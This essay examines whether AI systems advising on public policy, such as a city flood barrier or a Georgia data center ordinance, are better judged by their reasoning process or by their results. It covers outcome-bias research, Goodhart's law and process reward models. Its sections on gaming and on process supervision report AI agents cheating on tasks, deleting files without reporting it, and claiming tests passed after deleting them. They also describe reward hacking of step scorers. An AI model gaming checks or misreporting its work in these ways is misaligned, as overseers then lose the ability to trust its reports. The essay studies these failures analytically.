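# Judging AI policy decisions by their process rather than their results

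## What judging a policy decision by its process means

A policy decision is a choice made on behalf of a public body that binds or affects many people, such as a rule, a budget or a programme. Governments now use AI systems to advise on these decisions, to draft them and sometimes to make them, so somebody has to judge how well the systems do it. Outcome evaluation means judging a decision, or the system that made it, by what happened afterwards. Process evaluation means judging it by the evidence, reasoning and procedure behind it, given what the decision-maker could have known at the time.

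Suppose an AI system advises a city on whether to build a flood barrier that costs 100 million. There is a 10% chance of a flood that would do 2 billion of damage, all of which the barrier would prevent. The expected benefit is 10% of 2 billion, or 200 million. This is twice the cost, so the system recommends building the barrier.

| | Cost if the flood comes (10%) | Cost if it does not (90%) | Expected cost |
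|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Do not build | 2 billion | 0 | 200 million |

Nine times in ten, no flood comes and the city has spent 100 million on a wall that goes unused. An evaluator who looks only at the result would then mark down the recommendation to build. A second system might misread the 10% chance of a flood as 1%, put the expected benefit at 20 million, and advise against building. Its advice would look right nine times in ten. An evaluator who looks at the process would rate the first system above the second before anyone knew whether a flood would come, and would have no reason to change that rating afterwards.

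Judging a decision by its process is no more lenient than judging it by its result. The evaluator has to check the 10% estimate, because building the barrier pays only if the true chance of a flood is above 5%. If the system took its figure from the records of the wrong river, its advice was poor, even if the flood arrives next spring and the barrier saves the city 2 billion.

Most people do not judge decisions this way by default. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 692 people read about a heart patient. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Each participant read either that the operation succeeded or that it failed, then rated the decision to operate on a scale from -3 to 3. When the physician had made the decision, the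 average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gap also appeared among participants who thought outcomes should not count. Those participants were a minority, and the average answer to whether one should take the outcome into account was above 4 on a five-point scale.

### What a reviewer can examine

"Process" can mean the evidence used, the reasons stated, the procedure followed, or the computation that produced the choice. A decision can pass on one and fail on another, as a recent case from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, illustrates. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation based on the city manager's chat logs, the manager found data center rules that another Georgia county had proposed and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland.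 ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and the city council later passed the ordinance.

The data center ordinance that a Georgia city manager drafted with ChatGPT was based on bad evidence. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the text named a zoning district that the city apparently does not have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the water fees in it and called another a mistake. The council has since rescinded the ordinance. Anyone with a zoning map could have caught the zoning error on the day the ordinance was drafted, without waiting to see its effects.

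The procedure was also flawed, and would have been even if the text had been flawless. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, notes that the manager held no public hearing on the zoning decision, though Georgia law requires one. Courts that review public bodies often focus on such faults. *Judicial review*, the official guidance of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes such a case in Britain as a challenge to how a public body made its decision, not to whether its conclusion was right. It warns claimants that the body may be able to make the same decision again, lawfully.

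Stated reasons are the written argument that leads from the evidence to the choice. For the flood barrier, a reviewer can redo the multiplication and look for omissions, such as a failure to consider raising the existing embankments for a tenth of the price. But the reviewer cannot tell from the page whether the argument had anything to do with the recommendation. A system might favour barriers because its training data contained many approved barriers, and then write a respectable cost-benefit case. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel objects that people who hope for a more transparent, AI-assisted bureaucracy assume that the reasoning an agency displays is the reasoning it used.

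The remaining candidate for the process is the AI system's computation. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, whose hopes Broughel was answering, concedes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that the reasons for an advanced AI system's decision exist, "if anywhere", in its activations. These are the internal numbers that the network computes as it runs, and he writes that people cannot currently interpret them. He still thinks AI has an advantage over officials, because researchers can at least measure what happens inside a network. A human claims examiner may be wrong about her own reasoning without knowing it, and nobody can look inside her head to check.

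### Training, testing and review

A process check also does different work depending on when someone applies it.

During training, a judgment of a policy decision can supply the reward, the score that training pushes an AI system to increase. This score rarely measures quite what the designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score in a way they did not want. Suppose a city rewards its advisory system for low recorded flood damage. The system could earn that reward by recommending good barriers, or by recommending a narrower definition of "flood damage". Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems are rewarded for changing it.

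Scoring the process does not stop an AI system from gaming the score. Caputo observes that sophisticated officials learn to produce documents that survive review whatever the underlying reasoning was, and an AI system rewarded in training for good-looking reasons could learn the same thing. It would then give the city persuasive paperwork, whereas a system gaming an outcome score would alter the damage figures.

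A process check can also test a system before it gets a role. The benchmark *MoReBench* (2025), for example, tests moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion covers one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should contain or avoid, and carries a weight from -3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another AI model marks which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets, and the weights of those criteria add up to a score. A similar test for the flood barrier might give +3 for stating where the 10% comes from and -2 for treating thirty dry years as proof of safety.

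Such a test measures process only if it does not favor one conclusion over another. *MoReBench* checked this on 30 of its dilemmas by having experts write high-quality arguments for opposite answers. The two groups of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. Thirty dilemmas is a small sample, however. The benchmark also does not grade reasoning alone, since about a quarter of its criteria concern whether the advice is useful and whether it is illegal or harmful. Longer answers tend to score higher on similar benchmarks because they have more chances to meet a criterion, which is another example of Goodhart's law, so *MoReBench* adds a second score that corrects for length.

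Moral dilemmas differ considerably from government work. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) recommends tests built around a specific task, such as mapping the actors in a dispute or generating policy options, with the human's role and the scoring settled in advance. Evaluators could then check whether the system cited its evidence accurately. The paper also recommends comparing people working with AI against the institution's existing process. This seems right, because a system that misses some relevant evidence may still miss less than the current committee.

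The remaining use is reviewing a single decision after a system has been given its role. The reviewer needs a decision record, which stores the evidence, options, reasons and objections on which the decision was based. A good test score can't replace this record, because a system that passed every test last year may still have used data from the wrong river this morning.

### Adviser, drafter or decider

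How much a process check has to cover depends on what the AI system does. The system can be an adviser, which supplies analysis and options for a person to choose from, a drafter, which writes the text that people will have to obey, or a decider, whose output takes effect without anyone else choosing. *MoReBench* makes a similar split. The model is an adviser in roughly 59% of its dilemmas and acts on its own in the rest, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

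A system's official title is a poor guide to its role. Caputo would have agencies record whether each system is "advisory or determinative", whether a person reviews every output, only flagged ones or none, and whether those reviewers actually use their discretion. In Kingsland, ChatGPT was formally only a drafting aid, but Transformer found that it had written most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. The elected council passed the ordinance 3-0, and one member praised the work while saying he did not know who had put it together. When the people who vote add little reasoning of their own, judging the decision by its process mostly means checking how the drafter produced the text.

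Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Many of the others have nothing to do with policy, unlike the use of AI in rulemaking. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Good reasoning, the right to decide, and carrying it out

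Even if the flood system's analysis were perfect, the system would have no right to spend the city's 100 million. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he counts a command as legitimate when the way the state arrived at it makes it morally acceptable for the state to issue and enforce it. Good reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. A council that votes against the barrier because the river looked calm last year has reasoned badly, but it still has the right to make that decision.

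On Estlund's view, a procedure's authority still depends partly on how good it is at getting things right, although no single decision has to be right. A jailer is obliged to carry out the verdict of a properly conducted trial even when it is wrong, but would not be if juries decided at random, because a trial's authority comes partly from procedures that tend to find the truth. Estlund makes the same point about elections. Choosing by coin flip would treat everyone equally, since no one could change the result, but hardly anyone would accept being governed that way.

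The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes accounts that base legitimacy on consent, participation, reasons that all reasonable people could share, or good consequences. On the last view, which Jeremy Bentham held, legitimate policies and beneficial ones differ less. On the other views, a policy can be beneficial without being legitimate, even if the AI improves. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reason-giving, participation and review as first-order requirements for AI in government, alongside accuracy and efficiency.

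If the 2 billion in the flood barrier example counts houses at market value, the calculation gives more weight to protecting expensive districts than cheap ones. That is a political choice, but it looks like a technical input, and a reviewer who checked only the multiplication would miss it. Caputo calls passing such choices off as neutral outputs of a machine "value laundering".

Implementation is also separate from the decision process. The city may decide well, with full authority, and then build the barrier a metre too low. The term "process evaluation" can cause confusion here, because the UK government's evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book*, uses it for checking whether an intervention is being implemented as intended, and uses "impact evaluation" for measuring what the intervention changed. Someone doing a process evaluation in this sense would inspect the building works, while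 someone judging the decision process would read the file that led to the vote.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from AI alignment research and administrative law. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and in 2022 the research organisation Ought argued for supervising how systems reason instead of rewarding their results. Administrative law governs public agencies. Caputo traces American administrative law to the railway commissions of the late nineteenth century, whose rate-setting was too technical for judges to redo. Courts came to examine the agency's record and reasons instead. They still do so under arbitrary-and-capricious review, which allows US courts to set aside agency decisions that are unreasonable or not reasonably explained.

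Broughel thinks this inheritance is part of the problem. If agencies' incentives stay as they are, he expects AI to make their justifications look better without improving their decisions, and he wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. His worry about justifications is serious, but his remedy requires results that are evidence of how good the decision was. A city that built its barrier and then had ten dry years would have learned very little about whether it chose well.

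## Why results are weak evidence about a policy decision

The case against judging policy decisions by their results has four premises. Results depend on luck as well as judgment, and they arrive late. Nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. Once a measured result is rewarded, people and AI systems find ways to improve the measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. None of these premises holds for every policy decision, so each has to be checked against the particular decision.

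### How many results it takes

Suppose that good policy decisions succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 50%. An evaluator has no idea which kind she is looking at, so she gives each a 50% chance. Then she learns that the decision succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the decision was good is now

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.545,

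or about 55%. A failure would have lowered it to about 44%. A longer record helps less than one might expect. If a system's first ten decisions include six successes, which is exactly the rate of a good system, the chance that it is good is still only 55%. With 60 successes in 100 decisions, it reaches 88%.

Comparing two systems takes more data, because luck affects both records. Suppose a government wants a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the systems were equally good, this test would wrongly favour the new one 5% of the time, and if the new one really succeeded 60% of the time against 50%, the test would detect this 80% of the time. The number of decisions needed from each system is roughly

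n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 300.

In the normal distribution, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much luck there is in the two records, and the denominator is the square of the gap between their success rates. A city that makes five decisions a year as large as a flood barrier would need 60 years to collect 300.

| Success rate of the better system (the other succeeds 50% of the time) | Decisions needed from each |
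|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,200 |
| 60% | about 300 |
| 70% | about 70 |
| 80% | about 30 |

Results therefore reveal a terrible system fairly soon, but they are a poor way to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one, which is probably the comparison most governments will face. The formula also overstates how much results reveal, because it treats decisions as independent. A recession can make 20 well-judged spending programmes fail at once, and 20 failures with a single cause provide little more evidence than one failure does.

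A small sample can also teach an AI system the wrong lesson. Suppose developers train an adviser on the results from five cities, each facing the flood-barrier choice described earlier. There is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none of the five cities floods. Every barrier in the data then cost 100 million and prevented no damage, and the cities that refused to build lost nothing, so training pushes the system towards refusing. If one of the five cities does flood, the estimated risk is 20% and the system learns to build. Building is the right choice, but the estimate is double the true risk of 10%. A system that doubled every risk would also build on rivers with a 4% chance of flooding, where a barrier loses money.

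With data from 100 cities, there is only about a 2% chance of seeing so few floods that refusing looks cheaper. Few developers will find 100 comparable cities, though they could simulate them. But the simulated floods would depend on the odds the developers put in, so someone would still have to check the process by asking where those odds came from.

### How people read results

Noise in results matters more because evaluators often fail to allow for it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates a set of medical decisions with the odds stated, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from -3 to 3. Each decision appeared once with a good result and once with a bad one. The average rating was 0.70 higher when the result was good. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and lower in 9%.

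The students may have assumed that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. To rule this out, another experiment used monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so the gambler could not have known more than the participants did. Ratings on a scale from -30 to 30 were still about 10 points higher when the gamble won. This is outcome bias, which means giving weight to a result that adds no information about the quality of the decision.

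Later studies with far more people found the same thing. The heart-patient experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, which replicated part of this study, found gaps of 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The estimated gap among people who rejected judging by results was 0.64. This estimate is less certain because there were only 44 of them, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.21 and 1.08.

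*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, used a harder version of the heart operation scenario. The operation that succeeded carried an 8% risk of death and the one that failed only 2%, so the decision with the bad result was the better one. People still rated it lower, at 0.88 on average against 1.66 for the other. In a later wave of the survey, the averages were 1.04 and 1.64.

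*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) found that results swayed people's judgments whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. Participants in the experiment invested on behalf of others and could delegate the decision to an algorithm. The people they invested for then rewarded or penalised them. The investors, however, took no more or less risk when they knew they would be judged after the result, which is some evidence against the fear that judging people by outcomes always distorts their decisions.

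Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a field experiment in university courses where the same matching algorithm assigned presentation and project topics to 329 students. Lecturers told some classes that an AI had assigned the topics and others that they had done it themselves. They also told some classes that the process was fair. Neither statement affected how fair the students thought the allocation was or how much they trusted it. Students who liked their topic more gave higher ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students rated both their topic and the allocation in the same survey, and a lecturer's assurance that a process is fair gives students much less information than a chance to inspect it.

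AI systems may also get less credit for good luck than people do. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical prediction records, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A good record raised expectations most when people thought it was a human's. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) discuss earlier research which found that people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person. If both findings carry over to government, an AI adviser with average luck will have a worse reputation than an equally good official.

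Public bodies that expect to be blamed for bad results change their behavior to avoid blame. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics attacked US intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 plot and then for warning of Iraqi weapons that did not exist. An agency can respond by lowering its threshold for sounding an alarm after a missed threat and raising it after a false alarm. Each change reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the agency gets no better at telling real threats from false ones. A flood adviser that loses reward after a missed flood could similarly learn to recommend barriers everywhere.

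### Late results and missing alternatives

Ought lists policy among the tasks for which gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", and contrasts predicting 30-minute consequences with predicting 30-year ones. Developers can train a system to make 30-minute predictions by trial and error, but the first useful correction to a 30-year prediction arrives after three decades of decisions.

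With AI, the model that gave the advice will also be out of use by the time the results are known. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has reports on five models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a city builds a barrier on the advice of one of them, the results in the 2040s will be evidence about a model that the city stopped using long before. Engineers would still learn something about barriers, but the results would come too late to help anyone choose an adviser.

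Evaluators can instead use an early indicator, such as the number of homes with flood insurance. This helps only as far as the indicator predicts the final result, and the system can game the indicator more easily than the result.

To judge a decision by its results, an evaluator needs to know both what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and waiting does not reveal the second. Unemployment may fall after a city opens a training programme, but it might have fallen anyway. A flood barrier is unusually easy to judge, because a gauge in the river shows whether the water would have reached the houses without it. An evaluator has no similar way to measure how many businesses would have opened under zoning rules that a council rejected.

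Showing people how the alternative would have turned out does not make their judgments fair. In medicine, the result of the unchosen treatment is usually unknown, so Baron and Hershey used their gambles to show participants the result of the rejected option. Participants rated the choice about 5 points lower on the 60-point scale when the rejected option would have paid well, even though that result was also luck.

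Randomisation can supply the missing comparison for some policies. If a city offers its training programme in 40 neighbourhoods chosen at random and withholds it from 40 others, the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the programme's effect. This isn't possible when there is only one case to study, such as a country's constitution or a city's only river.

### Gaming

Goodhart's law predicts trouble when results become targets, and alignment researchers have put the idea in mathematical terms. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues distinguish the true objective r\*, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy r̃ that training rewards. The gap between them is

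Δ = r\* − r̃.

Early in training, a higher proxy score usually means better work. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs whose quality the proxy measures poorly, and the score can keep rising while performance on the true objective falls.

Public bodies manipulated performance figures long before AI. In England, the government set ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) recounts that inspectors found evidence in a third of the services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed widely about which calls counted as life-threatening. Some of the reported improvement may have been real, but the figures could not show how much.

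AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, also cheat for results. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

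This range suggests that gaming depends heavily on how developers train a model, so a government could avoid much of it by choosing its system carefully. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model the institute checked on its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as it is in most policy.

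Agents also cheat in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted.

A few bad results can also spread through a group of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents heard that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. An agency that let its agents learn from each other's accepted work could therefore teach all of them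 a trick that only some had found.

All of this evidence comes from computing tasks, where researchers can usually tell afterwards that an agent cheated. It is not known whether agents would game a policy target as often. They would have more room to do so, because what counts as "flood damage" is easier to dispute than whether a file was deleted. Agents can also game scores for their reasoning, so this premise counts against judging decisions by their results only where results are easier to fake than reasoning.

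### Where results are the better guide

When results come quickly and often and are hard to manipulate, they are a better guide than a review of the reasoning. A reviewer who shares the decision-maker's mistaken theory will approve the mistake every time, but enough results will expose it.

The history of AI supports this reply, as Ought concedes. Systems trained end to end on results did far better than early vision and language systems, which used structured steps that people understood. Evidence from human forecasters also supports it. Tetlock and Mellers list meteorologists and racetrack handicappers among the few well-calibrated groups, meaning that roughly 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. Both groups learn soon and often whether they were right.

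Baron and Hershey defend some uses of results. Someone who does not know how many red cards a deck holds can learn by drawing from it many times. Results are also fair evidence when the evaluator cannot see what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. This complicates process evaluation of AI, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked. A city that cannot trust what its adviser says about itself has more reason to consider results.

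So which policy decisions qualify? Besides speed, number and resistance to manipulation, there has to be some way of seeing the alternative.

| Decision | Wait for results | Comparable results | How to see the alternative | Likely way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a tax reminder | Weeks | Tens of thousands | Send two versions at random | Little scope, since payments show up in the accounts |
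| Timing of traffic lights | Days | Thousands of journeys | Alternate two timings | Push traffic onto streets without sensors |
| Which restaurants to inspect | Weeks | Hundreds | Inspect some at random | Record trivial violations |
| Job training programme | One to three years | Many trainees, few programmes | Allot places at random | Admit people who would have found work anyway |
| Flood barrier | Decades | One | River gauge | Redefine damage |
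| National tax reform | Years | One | None that is reliable | Choose a flattering start date |

Tax reminders meet every condition. By the formula above, an authority could detect a rise in payment from 50% to 51% by sending about 31,000 copies of each version, which would be a much better test of the wording than having a panel review the reasoning behind it. Traffic lights also qualify if the sensors cover the side streets. Restaurant inspections qualify only if some are random, since the city otherwise learns nothing about the kitchens it skips. The training programme falls in between. For the barrier and the tax reform, results come too late and too rarely to show whether the decision was sound. Even for the reminders, the results compare the letters only on payment, so a threatening letter might raise payment the most while also frightening people who owe nothing.

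Some decisions that don't meet these conditions have parts that do. The flood adviser could forecast the river's level every day, and the city could check each forecast against the gauge within a week. A bad record would be a good reason to distrust the adviser's 10% estimate, but a good record would be less reassuring, because a system can forecast ordinary weeks well and still misjudge a rare flood. Someone would still have to check how the adviser got from its daily forecasts to its flood estimate.

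## Supervising the steps of reasoning

Process supervision means training an AI system on feedback about each step of its reasoning, rather than only about the final result. A developer with no results to learn from could still train an AI flood adviser this way, if someone can tell good steps from bad ones.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this approach in their 2022 essay for Ought. People already trust some work before seeing its results. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds. They assume that a long task, such as advising on a policy, splits into short tasks that each make sense separately, that people can judge how well a system does the short tasks, and that nobody then needs to adjust the system according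 to how the long task turned out.

If this is true, developers can train systems for tasks whose results take decades to appear, and the systems have no outcome measure to game. Ought's main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. A person can check whether a study was a randomised trial without learning whether the supplements worked.

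### Splitting the flood-barrier decision

The flood-barrier decision splits into steps fairly naturally.

| Step | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| List the options | Whether each listed option is feasible |
| Estimate the chance of a flood | The river records and the statistical method |
| Estimate the damage | The property data and the assumed depth of water |
| Estimate what each option costs and prevents | Engineers' quotes and similar projects |
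| Compare costs and benefits | The arithmetic |
| Weigh what the sums leave out | Whether the analysis mentions the people who lose |

A reviewer could approve all six steps and still approve bad advice. The system might never list the cheaper option of raising the existing embankments, even if everything it writes about the barrier is true. The reviewer would notice the omission only if she thought of the embankments herself, and thinking of options is a large part of the work she wanted to delegate.

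Steps can also be reasonable separately but wrong together. The 10% might be the chance that the river rises at least three metres, while the 2 billion is the damage from a rise of four metres. Say that only one flood in five gets that high and the others do 600 million of damage. The expected benefit of the barrier is then

8% × 600 million + 2% × 2 billion = 88 million,

which is less than the barrier costs. One reviewer could correctly approve the 10% and another the 2 billion, and the city would still lose money.

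Supervision fails in a different way when a step involves weighing values. Two reviewers may disagree about how much to spend on protecting a poor district with cheap houses without either being wrong. If developers train the system on the majority's answer, it learns the political views of the reviewers they hired.

So a policy analysis can be only partly split into short tasks, and someone still has to judge the whole. Ought also concedes that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. End-to-end training adjusts every part of a system at once to raise the final score, and the parts gradually stop doing the jobs their names suggest. Ought hopes that a process-based system could resist this by having one component review proposed changes and reject those that make the system harder to understand. It admits that this looks less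 stable than the tendency to train for results. Developers would have to choose to include that component, and keep it even when a competitor's opaque system scored higher.

This objection seems weaker for policy, because end-to-end training needs a final score and a flood barrier doesn't provide one for decades. Cities do have quicker scores, such as whether the council adopts the advice, but training the whole flood adviser on adoption would make the part that estimates flood risk drift towards whatever figures councillors accept.

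### How a process reward model scores an argument

A process reward model is a model trained to score the individual steps of another model's reasoning. To build one, developers have a model write many step-by-step solutions, people label the steps as right or wrong, and the reward model learns to predict their labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual training objective, which is to minimise

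L = −Σ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

Here yᵢ is 1 if people labelled step i correct and 0 if not, and rᵢ is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct. Suppose people labelled a step incorrect because it uses records from the wrong river. The penalty is −log 0.1, or 2.3, if the model gave the step a 90% chance of being correct, and 0.22 if it gave a 20% chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

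Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that they have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the correct final answer. This method requires a known answer, so the labels depend on results. It also measures something slightly different from whether the step is correct, because a logically correct step does not always make a correct final answer more likely, as Liu and colleagues point out. The flood barrier decision has no known correct answer, so people would have to label the steps.

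Developers then have to turn the step scores into one score for the whole argument. They can use the last step's score, the product of all the scores, or the lowest score. The choice matters a good deal, as these three invented flood analyses show.

| Analysis | Step scores | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with one doubtful step | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
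| Short, using the wrong river | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Long and careful | 0.95 on each of 20 steps | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The last step's score is useless here because it covers only that step. It would be more useful if the labels recorded whether everything so far is correct, since a mistake about the river should then lower every later score. Multiplying the scores treats each step as a separate chance of error, so it penalises longer analyses. It ranks the careful analysis below the one with a doubtful step, and an adviser could raise its result by leaving out the paragraph on embankments. Using the lowest score avoids this problem but ignores every other step.

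### What the experiments in mathematics found

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. They found that feedback on the steps hardly changed how often models got the final answer right. Models trained to imitate human-written solutions gave the wrong final answer 22.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for models trained only on whether the final answer was right. When a reward model picked the best of 96 attempts, the rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%.

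Supervising the steps mattered more for the reasoning than for the final answers. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its explanation included the line "there are 2 days in a day". Among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found such mistakes in 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers without first imitating human solutions, and in 3.8% of those from a model trained with a process reward model.

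That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because another model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7% when a reward model chose among its attempts. The figures are also rough: the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if one was enough. The experiment suggests that a model needs some feedback about steps to reason correctly, but imitating good solutions may provide enough.

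Uesato and colleagues also trained some reward models only on whether final answers were right, yet the models' scores for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Mathematics looks like a special case, because bad steps seldom lead to right answers. The answer is therefore good evidence of whether the steps were sound. The researchers expect this to be less true elsewhere, such as when an assistant can raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. The link is also weak in flood policy, where a system that puts a 10% yearly risk at 1% still looks right nine years in ten.

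Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used harder problems and much more data than the 2022 study, including about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model chose among 1,860 attempts at each test problem and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. Scoring each attempt by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product gave 77.6%, so this change in scoring, which mattered so much in the invented flood analyses, hardly affected this test. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process reward model chose correctly 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers think the 2022 study found similar results for both methods because it had too few step labels.

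Their experiment tested only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions. Nobody trained the solver to raise its score, so it could not learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The model still accepted some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag and Bob moves a random ball back. The solution counted one way for each colour that both bags could end up as they began. There are two, because Bob then has two balls of the colour he received and can return either. The process reward model accepted the step, which contains the same kind of mistake as a flood analysis that leaves out the embankments.

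### Checkable answers and the return of proofs

By 2025, some leading developers had decided that step scores were not worth the trouble. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it gave up process reward models partly because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct. It also wrote that a model-based scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the scorer takes more computing power. Other papers also report reward hacking. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a training run in which the process score kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. In *Stop Summation* (2025), which favours training on the minimum step score rather than the sum, one setup taught a model to put its whole solution into a single step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*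 (2026) describes similar hacking.

DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers and a tidy format. One model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Within about a year, models trained this way were scoring so close to the maximum on such contests that the contests were of little further use as tests.

DeepSeek's method worked because a program could check the answers, so its success may count less against supervising steps in policy, where answers are harder to check. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, the company relied on data from human annotators and used only a few hundred training steps of reinforcement learning (training by reward). *DeepSeek-R1* also says that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers. A city could use one to choose among ten draft analyses without training the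 adviser on its scores. However, DeepSeek's difficulty in defining and judging a step would be worse in policy than in mathematics.

DeepSeek itself soon returned to checking reasoning. Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, and a model can reach a correct number by faulty logic. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward included the term

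R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score and s is the score that a mathematician gave the same proof.

A verifier could still get the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues added a second check on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. They then trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would accept, and rewarded it for reporting faults in its own work. With a lot of computing power, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

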